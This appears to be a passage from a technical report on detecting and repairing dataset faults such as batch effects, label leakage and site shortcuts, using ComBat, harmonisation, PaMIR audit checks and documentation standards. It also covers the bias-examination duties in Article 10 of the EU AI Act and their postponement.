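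The size of the problem depends on how uneven the design is. For the two hospitals, such an analysis would overestimate the effective sample size by a factor of 500/180, or about 2.8, according to the formula from Nygaard and colleagues. A significance test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would give them about 24% of the time. Adding more patients in the same proportions would not help.

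Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two. After correction with ComBat, 2,011 genes appeared to respond differently to the drugs, compared with 11 when the researchers left the data uncorrected and included batch in the statistical model. The gap was smaller in a more balanced experiment, with 1,003 genes after ComBat and 377 with batch in the model. They recommend a balanced design above all and, failing that, an analysis that accounts for batch directly.

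In *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* (2021), Li, Zhang and colleagues, including one of ComBat's creators, confirm the problem. They add that correction can also make real effects look less significant when the batches differ in spread. As a remedy, they estimate the correlations that the correction introduces and use them in the later analysis.

Correcting the data can still be better than leaving it uncorrected. In simulations reported in *iComBat*, ComBat reduced the false-positive rate from 0.972 to 0.113 under extreme imbalance and from 0.422 to 0.048 under mild imbalance.

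### Harmonisation before machine learning

If ComBat needs each patient's diagnosis to correct an image, it can't correct a new patient's image for a model meant to predict that diagnosis. Researchers who supply the diagnoses for their test data leak the answers to the model.

Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) measured both sides of this dilemma in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*. They predicted people's ages from brain scans at four sites, each with a different age range. The average error was 6.20 years without harmonisation. It rose to 15.93 years when they harmonised without supplying ages, because the correction removed the signs of age and the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. Supplying the ages cut the error to about 4 years, but that result depended on including the test patients' ages. When the sites had the same age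 range, harmonisation made little difference. The harmonisation calculation also breaks down when a site has no examples of one class, so the researchers had to keep a few examples of the rarer class at each site.

Their own method, PrettYharmonize, harmonises each test scan under several pretended ages and learns from the results which age fits best. Its error was 4.12 years, without leaking the true ages. But the method needs to know each scan's site, and because each site had its own age range, the site indicated a person's approximate age. That could explain some of the gain, which vanished when the age ranges were equal. On simulated data in which only the site predicted the label, the method did reduce accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, close to the correct 50%. *Imputation-Based Harmonization Mitigates Site Effects Without Data Leakage in Machine Learning Studies* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues,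 2026) proposes a related method that fills in the unknown outcomes statistically.

Removing technical differences through harmonisation may not improve predictions. Lozano-Montoya, Urbanos and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization*, applied ComBat to numerical features of tumour scans. In CT scans, correcting for one setting that affects image sharpness reduced a measure of batch effects from 0.276 to 0.032, while correcting for the scanner's manufacturer, a more obvious choice, reduced it only to 0.176. Yet their method changed the AUC for clinical outcomes by only −0.017 to 0.021 compared with no correction, and none of these changes was significant. The study could have missed effects of a few points. The technical differences may also have had little to do with the outcomes, leaving no shortcut to remove.

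Correction can also damage data that had no batch effect. *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses* (Antonsson and Melsted, 2025) tested eight correction methods on cells from the same dataset, randomly divided into two pretend batches. A good method should have changed almost nothing. In one dataset, 179 genes differed between two types of immune cell before correction, and two of the methods raised this number above 800. The paper recommends only Harmony, which adjusts a compressed summary of each cell and leaves the gene measurements unchanged. A developer can run the same test on any dataset before correcting it.

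The choice between similar methods can affect individual patients. *ComBatLS* compares two versions of ComBat on brain scans of 55,237 people. For 42.2% of them, the versions disagreed on whether at least one brain measurement was extremely high or low.

### An audit as a release gate

A developer can make the audit a condition of release, so that a dataset that fails is never published. In PaMIR, each of the eight checks for leaks has a set threshold. They include:

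| What the check examines | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Each numerical column | Its AUC for predicting default is between 0.05 and 0.95 |
| A loan's position in the file | Its correlation with default is below 0.1 |
| Whether a value is missing | The AUC is within 0.30 of chance |
| Whether a number is divisible by 6, 10 or 12 | The AUC is below 0.65 |
| Each category | No category of 30 or more loans has a default rate of at least 90% and half of all defaults |

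The divisibility check comes from a fault in a set of US small-business loans. The default rate was 3.6% when the recorded length in months was a multiple of 12 and 87.7% when it was not. Loans that ran to term had lengths in whole years, so the length column revealed the outcome, and Liashkov and colleagues removed it.

The researchers also test each check by recreating the leak it should catch and confirming that the check detects it, because a check that never fails a dataset might be broken.

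The limit of 0.95 for single columns is very lenient. In data from the lender Bondora, 31 columns contained information from after the loan decision, and only one exceeded the limit. The other 30 together predicted default perfectly. Liashkov and colleagues therefore also check whether the lender could have known each column's value when deciding on the loan. The 46 columns that passed this check gave an AUC of 0.768.

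PaMIR admitted 19 of the 26 datasets audited and rejected seven. It rejected three for licensing reasons, two because a feature revealed the label, one because a rule had generated the labels, and one because somebody had shuffled each column separately, which destroyed any real pattern. HMEQ, the dataset with rule-generated labels, had also been part of another benchmark, whose curators retired it in September 2026 after finding that its formatting and missing values revealed the classes.

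The checks run automatically whenever someone changes the benchmark, but only on the seven datasets hosted outside Kaggle. Contributors have to run them on the others themselves. None of the eight checks is designed to compare cohorts within a dataset, such as Bondora's borrowers in Estonia, Finland and Spain.

### Pass marks and re-testing

The developer should set the pass thresholds before starting the repair, because it is tempting to loosen one that the repaired dataset narrowly misses. Lozano-Montoya and colleagues' method corrects the data only if the expected benefit exceeds a threshold, which they chose on simulated batch effects and then applied unchanged to real scans. The method left the data uncorrected in 99.2% of simulations without a batch effect and found the right cause in 92.9% of those with one. These rates may be slightly optimistic, because they come from the same simulations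 used to choose the threshold.

The criterion for passing a repaired dataset depends on the repair. After subsampling, a source classifier may still identify the hospital almost perfectly, but the dataset can pass if hospital and disease are now unrelated. After harmonisation, the same result would mean the repair had failed. Harmonised data also needs two scores, one for how well a model can still recognise the source and one for how well it can do the task, because erasing everything from the images would also hide the source. *RiTex*, which introduces an alternative to ComBat, reports both. On 48 of 50 datasets, the batch was harder to detect after RiTex than after ComBat, while the average AUC for the medical task stayed about the same.

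Small subsamples can also fail by chance. With only 200 diseased and 200 healthy patients left after subsampling, a strict limit of 0.1 on the standardised mean difference in age would reject about a third of subsamples with no underlying age bias.

The auditor should repeat all the checks after a repair, because fixing one attribute can unbalance another. If the developer used weights, the checks have to use them too. If a source classifier helped to select the examples, the auditor can't use it to judge the result, as LAION-MI showed, and needs a new one, preferably with different features. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. If a check misses a remaining fault 20% of the time, a developer who tries five independent repairs, none of which works, has a 67% chance that at least one will pass. The audit report should therefore include the failed attempts.

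### What to record

The next user of a dataset needs to know about its faults and any repairs. Nygaard and colleagues found that researchers often described their use of ComBat in a sentence or two, without stating whether they had supplied the groups. Readers then can't tell whether the results are affected.

For health data, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, set out the STANDING Together recommendations, which draw on contributions from more than 350 people in 58 countries. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 concern documentation. They ask the people who assemble a dataset to describe, among other things:

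- where the data originated, and how the curators sampled and combined the sources
- changes over time in the population, medical practice or equipment
- which groups the dataset contains, and which expected groups are missing
- how much data is missing, why, and whether this differs between groups
- any changes to the original data, with the reasons and methods

Alderman and colleagues also advise sharing the original data with the modified version where possible. For the two hospitals, the record would include the source-by-label table before and after the repair, the rule for choosing the 400 images, and a list of the 1,600 left out. Another developer could then undo the repair or choose a different one.

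The recommendations are voluntary and are not meant to be used as a checklist. Under them, missing information counts as a limitation in its own right, and it can also block a repair. In the CT collection that Lozano-Montoya and colleagues used, 23% of the records lacked the sharpness setting that turned out to matter most.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and test data for possible biases. It covers biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A hospital shortcut that causes missed diagnoses would be a bias of this kind. Providers will also have to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases, and identify gaps in the data. The article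 doesn't prescribe a statistical test or pass mark.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). The business federation FEDIL lists credit scoring among the stand-alone systems, so the earlier date matters for models like those PaMIR tests. The delay is meant to give European standards bodies time to publish detailed guidance on compliance.

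An auditor may need sensitive information, such as patients' ethnicity, to check for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment to the Act extends the legal basis for processing personal data for certain kinds of bias detection.
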